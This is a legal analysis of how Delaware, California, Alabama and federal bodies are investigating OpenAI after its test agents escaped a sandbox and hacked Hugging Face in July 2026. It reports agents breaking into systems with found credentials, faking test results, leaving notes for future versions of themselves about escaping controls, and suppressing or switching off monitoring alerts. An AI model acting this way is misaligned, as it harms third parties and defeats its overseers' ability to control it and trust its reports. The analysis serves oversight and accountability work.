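The subpoena defines "OpenAI" very broadly, to include the operating companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the employees, officers, agents and board members of each. Read literally, this definition requires OpenAI to produce relevant emails belonging to members of the Safety and Security Committee. The subpoena defines "July 2026 Intrusion" just as broadly, to include any unauthorized access by OpenAI's agents that month. That would include the 19 July break-in to the company's own research computers.

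| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The hack and the test behind it | 2, 3, 4, 7 | All documents on both; every system and account involved; how OpenAI found out; all materials on the "pre-release" model |
| People | 1, 8, 9 | Names of everyone involved; names of everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and the related documents |
| Safeguards | 5, 6, 14 | A description of the safety measures for this test, with documents; policies for testing in general, and any concerns that they were missing |
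| Harm | 10 | Enough documents to establish all damage and loss |
| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other cases of agents using credentials they had found or breaking into systems; notes that agents left for later versions of themselves |
| Similar tests | 16 | All materials on past and current tests of advanced hacking, including ExploitGym |

OpenAI had to answer some requests in writing. It also had to explain who had destroyed any missing document, when, and why. An employee had to swear that the search was thorough and that nobody had falsified any of the company's documents. The employee would need to qualify that oath, because OpenAI's agents had faked some of their test results.

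The requests for the names of staff who raised concerns are the most contentious. Witnesses who warned OpenAI before the hack could show what the company knew. But OpenAI would have to compile the list itself, which would identify its internal critics to its managers and lawyers. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* points out that the requests are in tension with the August letter in which 15 attorneys general, including Marshall, asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Delaware could reduce the risk by inviting employees to contact its investigators directly.

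A judge applying Delaware's test might narrow some of these requests. The ones about other incidents and similar tests have no start date, and "all materials" about a model could include its entire training data. But Delaware courts have sometimes allowed requests with an open-ended period, and a judge who found a request too broad could narrow it instead of quashing the whole subpoena.

### Records about the nonprofit's oversight

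Alabama's requests concentrate on the test and the company's response. A state that also supervises the nonprofit would have reason to ask how OpenAI's directors oversaw such tests. It is an inference that Delaware wants any of the following records, but each would help it check the 2025 commitments:

- The Safety and Security Committee's minutes and briefing papers on agent testing. They would show whether it reviewed the July test in advance.
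- The contract that gives the committee its approval right, and the 2024 board resolution on its authority. Delaware may already have copies from its review.
- Every report of the May and June warnings that reached a director, with the time it arrived. These would show whether Kolter received the same safety information as the company's board.
- OpenAI PBC's board papers on the cost and timing of monitoring. A slide that weighed monitoring against a launch date would be evidence on the mission-only rule.
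- The Foundation's requests for staff, records or technical help, and the company's replies.

Judge Taylor's doubts in 1973 about directors' minutes suggest that asking for all of them would be risky. Delaware has a better justification now than it had then, because its Department of Justice made the committee's oversight of model development a condition of the restructuring. Asking only for minutes since October 2025 about agent testing, security incidents and monitoring would still be safer.

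## The legal claims Delaware could bring and their remedies

Delaware has not disclosed which law, if any, it suspects OpenAI of breaking. It could claim that the company broke the 2025 commitments, that the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglected their duties, or that OpenAI misled consumers or failed to protect their data. On the public facts, none of these cases would be easy to win. Delaware is best placed to sue the directors, because almost nobody except its attorney general can go to court over how a charity is managed. The consumer case looks weakest, since nobody has identified a Delaware consumer harmed by the hack.

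### Breach of the 2025 commitments

Jennings would have to show that OpenAI made a binding promise and then broke it. Whether the promises are binding depends on how a judge would read the Statement of No Objection.

A judge might treat the Statement as a contract because OpenAI accepted limits on its new structure and Jennings gave up an immediate challenge to it. The Delaware Office of the Governor called the outcome a "settlement", and Not For Private Gain refers to both states' documents as "restructuring agreements". Neither label came from someone who negotiated the terms, so both are weak evidence. Whitmer noted that the Statement, unlike California's memorandum, was not jointly signed. That would matter less if OpenAI had accepted Delaware's terms in letters or a board resolution. Jennings's office should have any such papers. OpenAI has also referred publicly to its commitments to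 both states, most recently when it appointed Christiano.

The Delaware Department of Justice described the commitments differently in 2025, announcing that Jennings had secured them "as a condition to issuing" her Statement. On that reading, a broken promise would free her to object to the restructuring again, but would not by itself make OpenAI liable. Her power to object was stronger before the deal closed. Investors have since put billions more into the company, and a judge would hesitate to undo a transaction if doing so would harm people who had no part in the breach.

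OpenAI could argue that the Statement only records what the company intended to do. Even then, Delaware could use it as evidence that the directors knew what the state expected of them. Some of the promises are also binding regardless of the Statement's status. The mission-only rule, for example, is in OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation, which binds the company's directors.

The most convincing reading of OpenAI's promises is that they were a condition it accepted in exchange for something valuable, which is close to a contract. Delaware's lawyers would probably argue that the promises were both a condition and a contract. They could add that Jennings reasonably relied on the promises when she let the deal close, since Delaware judges sometimes enforce a promise on that ground even without a contract.

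No judge ordered OpenAI to keep its 2025 commitments, so the company would not be in contempt of court if it broke them. Jennings would have to file a new lawsuit to enforce them. Under the Delaware Code, when a hospital or similar nonprofit converts to a for-profit business, the attorney general first determines how much of its value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery must approve the figure. Delaware has no equivalent procedure for a nonprofit that develops AI.

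Delaware's attorney general couldn't sue under California's memorandum, which applies only to its parties, but she could quote it. OpenAI agreed in it that the Foundation's directors owe duties under Delaware law to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", according to the California Department of Justice. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue in a Delaware court that the directors answer to nobody outside the organization.

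Delaware's strongest points are the missing monitors and the doubt over whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the July test. But none of the published commitments required OpenAI to monitor its tests automatically, and no public evidence shows that anyone overrode the committee. OpenAI's best defense is that it kept the promised structure in place but its staff made operational mistakes. That defense would fail if the company's records showed that it needed the committee's approval for such a test and never sought it, or that it gave its own directors safety information it withheld from Kolter.

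If Delaware proved a breach, it would normally ask a court to order OpenAI to keep its promise. Damages would make little sense, because the state lost no money.

### The attorney general's power over charities

The leading Delaware case on suing a charity's directors is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. It arose from a family quarrel over the F.M. Kirby Foundation, which Fred Kirby's grandfather set up in 1931. For years, Fred was the only member with the power to choose directors. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members, and two years later they removed his three siblings from the board.

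Attorney General Charles Oberly joined the siblings' lawsuit on behalf of the public. He also challenged a deal in which the charity had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for shares in American Express. All four directors who had approved the swap held large amounts of Alleghany stock.

Oberly lost on every point, but the court confirmed his authority to sue. It ruled that a charity's beneficiaries are in the same position as a business corporation's stockholders, and that the attorney general has the power and the duty to represent them in court. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy*, the judge quoted an English legal treatise that traced this much older idea to the Crown's role as guardian of all charities.

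Hardly anyone else can bring such a case. *Enforcing the Duties of Nonprofit Fiduciaries* (Morrison, 2015) observed that nonprofits largely regulate themselves, with state attorneys general and the federal tax authority holding most of the power to intervene, and argued for letting more beneficiaries sue. In Delaware, donors generally can't sue once they have given their money outright, according to the Court of Chancery's *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979). Oberly complained that beneficiaries had to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official", and the court replied that Delaware law had put the burden on him. An individual member of the public would probably also struggle to claim a special right to sue OpenAI's directors if Jennings chose not to.

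Her office uses this authority even in small cases. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026), decided by a Delaware Court of Chancery magistrate in April, concerned a charity whose only director had died. The founder's widow wanted the court to backdate her election to the board so that it would cover about $80,000 in donations. The attorney general supported her appointment but opposed the early date, and the magistrate refused to backdate it. Marion Quirk, the Delaware DOJ's director of consumer protection, represented the state, so even if her unit issued the OpenAI subpoena, the investigation could still concern the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

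*Oberly* also sets the standard for judging those directors. They have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and they exceed their authority if they do something that clearly threatens either. But judges can't second-guess the wisdom of a decision that is valid on its face. Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids deals in which a trustee has a personal interest, but the court chose the more flexible rules for corporations. That helps OpenAI, which told Bonta in a May 2025 letter that critics were wrong to accuse it of breaching a "purported charitable trust".

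Directors with interests on both sides of a deal face a tougher test under *Oberly*. They must prove that the price and the negotiations were fair, unless a neutral body has approved the deal. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI PBC. If the Foundation gave up its right to free staff from the company, Delaware could argue that those nine had to justify the decision, although the other two directors, Kolter and Christiano, could protect it by approving it independently. The argument would help Delaware less with the hack itself, because the July test was not a transaction between the two organizations.

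*Oberly* would make it hard for Jennings to reopen the Foundation's 26% share. The court wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge a transaction "would effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries", and Jennings went further by formally declining to object. OpenAI would therefore have a strong answer unless she could show that the company had given her false information or broken a condition. But she can't have ratified a failure of oversight that happened nine months after the Statement.

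### The duty to monitor central risks

The Foundation's directors did not design or run the July test. To hold them responsible for it, Delaware would have to rely on their duty of oversight, which the Court of Chancery set out in *In re Caremark* (1996). In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that proving a breach requires showing that directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Both require proof of bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest kind of corporate claim to win.

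*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the closest parallel that favors Delaware. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder inspected the company's records and found no board committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no sign in the minutes that directors had heard about the contamination found in tests. Blue Bell answered that its managers ran safety programs and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to make an effort to monitor it. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable.

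Because *Oberly* applies corporate law to charities, a judge would probably hold the Foundation's directors to the same duty. Controlling dangerous models is at least as central to the Foundation's mission as food safety was to Blue Bell's business.

But OpenAI had a board committee for this risk, and Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, so Delaware would struggle to show that the directors made no effort at all. It would have a better argument if the records showed that the committee reviewed only models approaching release and had no way to learn of accidents in internal tests. A policy that managers followed among themselves wouldn't substitute for board oversight, just as Blue Bell's safety programs didn't.

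Alternatively, Delaware could try to prove that the directors ignored warnings. The case would be much stronger if a director knew about the agents' escape in May or the alert of 27 June and did nothing. No public evidence shows that any director knew about either.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that directors breached their duties, as a lawsuit over the 2020 cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds shows. Hackers used the company's software to reach its customers, and stockholders accused its directors of failing to oversee cybersecurity. The responsible committee had not reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. Glasscock, the judge who later dismissed KDM's petition over a Delaware subpoena, dismissed the claim in 2022. He found the board's oversight poor but saw no bad faith. He noted that successful oversight claims had usually involved companies that broke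 the law rather than misjudged a business risk.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's directors would be judged on what they knew and tried to do at the time. If the committee had asked about the missing monitors before the July test and accepted an assurance that the sandbox was secure, it would have made a mistake in good faith. If a director had instead read the 27 June alert and told staff to ignore it because stopping would delay a product, Delaware would have strong evidence of bad faith, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

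Jennings would have two advantages over a stockholder. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must usually first show that its board can't fairly decide whether to sue. Jennings represents the beneficiaries in her own right, so she probably wouldn't have to show this. She can also subpoena records before filing a case, including emails and incident reports that aren't in the formal minutes.

OpenAI would point to its working committee, the delays the committee had requested and the safeguards it introduced after the hack. If Delaware won, the most useful remedy would be an order requiring the Foundation to build a proper system for reporting incidents to its board. Damages are less likely. Delaware corporations commonly exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. They can't exempt directors for bad faith, but even then Delaware would have to calculate what the hack cost the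 Foundation.

### Who can enforce the duties of OpenAI PBC

Jennings has no comparable authority to sue the directors of OpenAI PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors must balance interests that include those of people the company affects, but they owe no legal duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Section 367 lets stockholders sue over the balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares.

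The Philadelphia Inquirer put OpenAI's value at around $500 billion in November 2025, making a 2% stake worth about $10 billion. Microsoft could meet the 2% requirement alone, but most employees and smaller investors could not. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall sharply, to the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

Stockholders are also unlikely to push for safety, because most invest to make money and have little reason to complain that directors pursued profit too eagerly, unless an accident threatens the value of their shares. According to an automated summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, nobody had yet held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing its public mission. Michael Dorff, who teaches business law at UCLA and has written a book on public benefit corporations, argued with Whitmer in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to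 the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that it was up to the two attorneys general to keep the mission enforceable. They wrote the piece before the final terms came out.

Whitmer expects the mission-only rule to make a stockholder lawsuit easier to win, because the certificate leaves directors no other interests to balance on safety and security. Stockholders with less than 2% of the stock might also be able to sue. California's memorandum describes the rule as consistent with Section 141(a), the general provision on a board's authority, and a stockholder could make the untested argument that a suit to enforce the rule is unrelated to the balancing duty covered by Section 367.

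The most practical route for Jennings is through the Foundation. It owns far more than the 2% of OpenAI PBC needed to sue the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Jennings can't make that choice for the Foundation, but she could argue that its directors breach their duty to the mission if they ignore serious safety failures at a company they control. The Foundation's directors would have a conflict of interest, because nine of them would be deciding whether to sue or remove themselves.

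In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that a corporation's officers, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings to their superiors. If a senior OpenAI executive knew about the June alert and kept it from the board, the company could have a claim against that executive. On-call engineers would probably not count as officers.

### Consumer fraud and data security

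A consumer case would avoid having to prove what directors knew. Section 2513 of Delaware's Consumer Fraud Act prohibits deception and unfair practices in connection with selling or advertising goods and services. The state doesn't have to prove that anybody believed a false statement or lost money because of it. It also doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive, since the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Stephenson v. Capano Development* (1983) that a careless misstatement can be enough. If the complaint is that a company left something out, the state must show that the company meant people to rely on the omission.

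Delaware would still need to identify a statement that misled people and was connected to a sale. OpenAI has made several statements that an investigator might examine.

| Statement | Why it might be misleading | Connection with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| The July test environment was "highly isolated" | Agents had reached the internet in May, and again from this test | Weak: OpenAI was explaining an accident, though it may also have wanted to reassure customers |
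| OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion | Weak, for the same reason |
| OpenAI would apply extra safeguards to models with high cyber risk | The Midas Project claims that it released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | Stronger: OpenAI offered this model to customers |
| OpenAI would publish certain risk assessments | The Midas Project claims that some were missing when Astra came out | Stronger, if customers relied on that promise when choosing the product |

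The statements most closely related to the hack are therefore the hardest to link to a sale. OpenAI could reply that it labeled its July findings preliminary and published a much fuller account in August. It could also argue that the wording of its policy statements was ambiguous, as it already has over GPT-5.3-Codex. Internal messages showing that staff knew a statement was false when OpenAI published it would weaken both defenses.

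Delaware could also claim that the test was an unfair practice. It would normally have to show that the test caused, or was likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The agents created a danger, but OpenAI was not selling anything when it ran the test, and its research model was never a product. The Alabama Attorney General's Office faces the same difficulty in asking whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke state law.

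The case would also need a connection with Delaware. OpenAI does business with Delaware residents, so Jennings could probably challenge a misleading statement in its marketing. It is much less clear whether the hack harmed anyone in Delaware. Nobody has disclosed whether any of the 14 Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents found, or any of the owners of the five datasets they opened, were Delaware residents.

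Delaware requires businesses that hold residents' personal information to take reasonable steps to protect it. A data security claim under that requirement has a further problem, because the company holding the customer data in July was Hugging Face, the victim of the hack. OpenAI says the intrusion did not affect its own customers' data, and the secrets its agents read on 19 July were passwords and keys for its research systems. Delaware might argue that OpenAI became responsible for the stolen credentials once its agents had stored them, but that would extend the law beyond the companies it was written for, which collect data in the ordinary course of business.

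### Remedies, from new promises to revoking a charter

Jennings could first ask OpenAI for new commitments, which wouldn't require a court to find wrongdoing. She might ask the company to report serious safety incidents to her office, get the committee's approval before testing models with their filters off, and pay for staff who report only to the committee. Such an agreement is the most likely outcome if the records show poor oversight but no bad faith. OpenAI would avoid a trial shortly before a possible stock market listing, and Delaware would get protections that the 2025 terms lack. To avoid another argument about whether the commitments are binding, Jennings should have OpenAI sign them and ask a judge to make them a court order, so that OpenAI would risk contempt if it broke them.

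If OpenAI refused, Delaware could ask the Court of Chancery to order the company to keep an existing commitment or to stop a practice that threatened the Foundation's mission. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, doubted that a judge could easily decide what counts as reasonable AI safety, though he thought it might be easier after something had gone wrong. Whitmer replied that Delaware's judges are used to complicated disputes. The court could supervise an order to give the committee certain records much more easily than an order to make testing safe.

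The state could lose the chance to get such an order if it delays. The Kirby Foundation's certificate required at least three members, but Fred Kirby served alone for eleven years. The Delaware Supreme Court thought that a timely lawsuit would have forced him to appoint others. By the time anyone sued, he had filled the places, so there was nothing left to order. OpenAI could similarly correct a breach before Jennings went to court.

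Financial penalties would come mainly from the consumer law, which allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unlawful. The total would depend on how a judge counted violations. One misleading blog post might count as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $10,000. If the judge counted every sale separately and 10,000 Delaware customers had bought a subscription because of a false claim, the maximum would be $100 million. The judge could also order refunds. None of the eight published commitments sets a fine for breaking it.

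Removing directors would be far more drastic. In *Oberly*, Fred Kirby had deceived his fellow directors and broken the charity's certificate, but the court refused to remove him because nobody had proved that he had harmed the charity financially or profited from his conduct. Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporation law also provides a procedure for removing directors, but it requires an earlier criminal conviction or a judgment that the director was disloyal. On the public evidence, no OpenAI director comes close to either standard.

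As a milder alternative, Oberly had asked the court to leave the Kirby family on the board but appoint enough independent directors to outvote them. The judges found it inconsistent that he accused the directors of disloyalty but was willing to let them stay. The Court of Chancery can appoint directors to a charity, but the recent examples the attorney general listed in the Marks case all involved charities with no directors or members left. If Jennings wants more independent people on the Foundation's board, she would probably do better to negotiate for them.

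The most severe remedy is revoking a corporation's charter, which ends its legal existence. Under Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to do this for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Judges have reserved revocation for sustained wrongdoing, and a single badly supervised test would almost certainly not qualify. Revocation would also defeat Delaware's purpose. Dissolving the Foundation would eliminate the body that appoints OpenAI PBC's directors and houses the Safety and Security Committee. If the state instead dissolved OpenAI PBC, the Foundation would lose most of the wealth it is supposed to use for the public.

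## Other state and federal investigations of the hack

By November 2026, at least three states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack: Alabama, California and Delaware. California then sued. Its complaint is the most detailed case any state has made public against OpenAI over the hack, and it describes how the company responded to an investigative subpoena.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Law involved |
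|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Sent OpenAI a letter of demands | State and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy |
| 20 August | Alabama | Issued a subpoena | State deceptive trade practices law |
| September | Members of a US Senate subcommittee | Sent letters | Congress's power to gather information |
| September | California | Opened an investigation and, on the 30th, served a subpoena | California law |
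| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Issued demands for information | Federal Trade Commission Act |
| By 2 November | Delaware | Served a subpoena | Unknown |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | State laws on unfair competition and public nuisance |

This list excludes the subpoena that New York served on 12 June on behalf of 42 attorneys general, because it came before the hack and concerned the safety of ChatGPT users. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that at least eight states have separately sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states claim that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Those cases depend on customers' conversations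 with ChatGPT, so they share little evidence with an inquiry into an internal test.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote to Altman on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack. Fourteen other attorneys general joined her: six from the South (Texas, Florida, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma and South Carolina), four from the Midwest (Indiana, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska), three from the West (Utah, Idaho and Montana) and Pennsylvania's. All 15 were Republicans, while Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, so concern about the hack crosses party lines.

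*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists three demands: that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant records, ensure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities, and stop all tests of the kind that led to the hack until it can show that it can run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

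The first demand has the most practical value. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (MLex, 2026) reports that it covered everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion", including the agents' use of other companies' accounts and services. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) adds that the states also wanted any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Companies routinely delete old logs and messages, but once a company expects a lawsuit, a court can penalize it for destroying evidence. After this letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect one. Delaware didn't join the letter but benefits from it, because records that OpenAI kept for the 15 states should still exist when Jennings asks for them.

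The demand to stop testing was only a request, because an attorney general needs a court order to halt a company's research. By then, OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym and stopped using the research model.

Bird said in her announcement that the AI "weaponized itself". This is in tension with her complaint that OpenAI ran the test badly, because blaming the model makes OpenAI look less responsible. California later took care to avoid this problem. Of the 15 states, only Alabama is known to have followed the letter with a subpoena about the hack.

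### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The September letters from members of the Senate subcommittee put political pressure on their recipients but did not legally require them to answer. If a recipient refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena. Congress can't penalize OpenAI for careless testing under existing law, but it can question executives in public and write new rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has more direct power. According to Duball, reports emerged on 30 September, the day before Bonta announced his subpoena, that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC issued its demands on 14 October.

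The FTC can examine several AI companies at once and seek orders that apply across the country, which no single state can easily do. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban. Like Delaware's consumer lawyers, it would also struggle to show that the hack injured consumers.

### California's subpoena and OpenAI's response

California attorney general Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the hack by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He was also watching whether other AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

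Bonta served his subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. By then his investigation covered more than the Hugging Face hack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an investigation of "incidents" resulting from OpenAI's operations and models.

Six and a half weeks later, California's attorney general sued, partly because he was dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its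 AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports California's allegation that the company "failed to substantially comply".

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. Six and a half weeks is a short time for a large company to search its records, but OpenAI had already told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. It must have had some record of the incidents to count them, and a list with dates and outcomes would not have taken long to produce. Bonta said the company "failed to provide the detailed information we requested" about the incidents, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model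 Loss of Control* (2026).

Bonta had been on better terms with OpenAI a year earlier. In September 2025, he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about children's use of ChatGPT and found the company responsive, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Bonta's experience in 2026 is the best available guide to what Delaware might receive. If OpenAI sends Jennings the same kind of material, she will get little beyond what is already on the company's website. She could then negotiate for more, ask the Superior Court to enforce her subpoena, or sue without the internal records, as Bonta did.

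### What California alleges

California filed its lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI PBC (in full, OpenAI Group PBC) and up to 100 people or organizations that California has not yet identified. Plaintiffs in California often include such placeholders so that they can add defendants later, who could include executives here.

The main allegations concern OpenAI's conduct before the hack:

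- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, after removing safeguards that its public products have.
- In the weeks before the hack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- It had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.
- It broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, one of these was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.
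- It had an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

OpenAI's own chronology supports much of the first two allegations. The company has admitted that it switched off its filters and ran no chain-of-thought monitors, and its staff had traced an alert to this test by 27 June. But the phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different degrees of blame, and California will need internal messages to show which one applies. The allegation about culture will probably be the hardest to prove. California makes all its factual claims "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet had to prove them.

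The complaint also simplifies how OpenAI found out. It says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's chronology, the company made the connection itself, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Either way, OpenAI found out too late to stop it.

In its complaint, California dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems. It calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but chose to test them in a weak environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. An AI agent can't be a defendant, so California has to connect the harm to decisions that people at OpenAI made.

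The lawsuit's most important new information is the number of incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), or 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Focal News also reports allegations that agents broke into city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) adds that some incidents involved access to personal information. The complaint's introduction mentions foreign government databases of sensitive health information, databases of widely used computer code, and informational websites.

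These incidents could change the assessment of harm, because the July intrusion exposed little information about ordinary people. But "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in at a hospital, so OpenAI's agents did not necessarily commit 80 hacks. It would be most useful for Delaware to know whether any incident exposed its residents' data.

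Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's later publications, according to the Associated Press. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both are awkward for OpenAI because better monitoring is one of its main responses to the hack. However, its willingness to publish unflattering results somewhat weakens the accusation of secrecy.

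### California's two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. It also argues that having inadequate safeguards was itself a violation of consumer protection law, according to Katz (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

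This law covers business practices generally, whereas Delaware's Consumer Fraud Act covers only those connected with a sale or an advertisement. Bonta therefore has a stronger argument than Delaware does that his state's law applies to a test of a model OpenAI never sold. OpenAI can still argue that nobody bought ChatGPT based on what the company had said about its research environment.

The second claim is public nuisance, which states have traditionally used against hazards such as polluted water or a blocked road. According to Xinhua, the provisions address interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. This claim doesn't depend on a sale or a misleading statement, so it fits an accident during research more naturally.

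California has won with this theory before. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld a public nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Lead paint was still on the walls when that case reached court, but the July test is over, so California needs to show that the danger continues. The 80 incidents and the October report about disabled monitoring help show this, while OpenAI will point to the protections it has added since July.

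California wants four things from the court:

- orders that make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the danger;
- a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- any profits that came from the violations.

As in Delaware, the size of the penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two OpenAI organizations would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that raised $122 billion in March. If the judge counted every California customer who saw a misleading statement, and there were a million, the two could together owe $5 billion. Profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI earned nothing directly from the test.

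The court orders matter most because they could turn OpenAI's voluntary changes into legal duties. The company would then risk contempt of court if it dropped its monitoring to save time or money. A court order might also have prevented disputes over how long a precaution should last. Headwaters Wire reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

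### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out, and also points to its work since July. Pusateri listed the technical and independent reports it has published, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI announced its pilot with four outside evaluators on the day of the lawsuit, according to Mills.

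Pusateri described misbehaving agents as a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The FTC's inquiry also covers other developers, which partly answers the complaint of unfair treatment. Pusateri's argument also makes it hard for OpenAI to say that it could not have foreseen the hack, since it implies that the whole industry knew about the danger.

OpenAI's later safeguards are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether the company broke the law in July. A judge satisfied with the new monitoring might see less need for an injunction but could still impose penalties for earlier violations.

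### The 2025 memorandum and the comparison with Delaware

California's lawsuit does not appear to rely on the memorandum that Bonta negotiated with OpenAI in 2025. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press reports a claim that OpenAI breached the memorandum. In May, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project. Neither of the lawsuit's two claims would require a court to reopen the restructuring.

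Bonta may have left the memorandum out because he cannot yet prove a breach. He would need to know what the Safety and Security Committee reviewed and what the directors knew, and he says OpenAI has not given him detailed internal records. Much of his evidence for the two existing claims comes from OpenAI's public statements and the admissions in its August report. He may be able to add a claim about the memorandum later if he obtains the missing records through the lawsuit. The agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where the lawsuit already is.

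Although the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant, the case is not about the nonprofit's governance. The complaint's opening paragraph groups the Foundation and OpenAI PBC together as "OpenAI", and its introduction does not distinguish the actions of the Foundation's directors from those of the company's managers. That distinction would be central to a Delaware case about directors' duties.

Bonta is better placed to ask whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public, because OpenAI has its headquarters in California and the state's consumer and nuisance laws apply to careless conduct without proof of what a director knew. Delaware law governs the duties of both boards, and Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so she would be better placed to ask whether the directors supervised the company properly.

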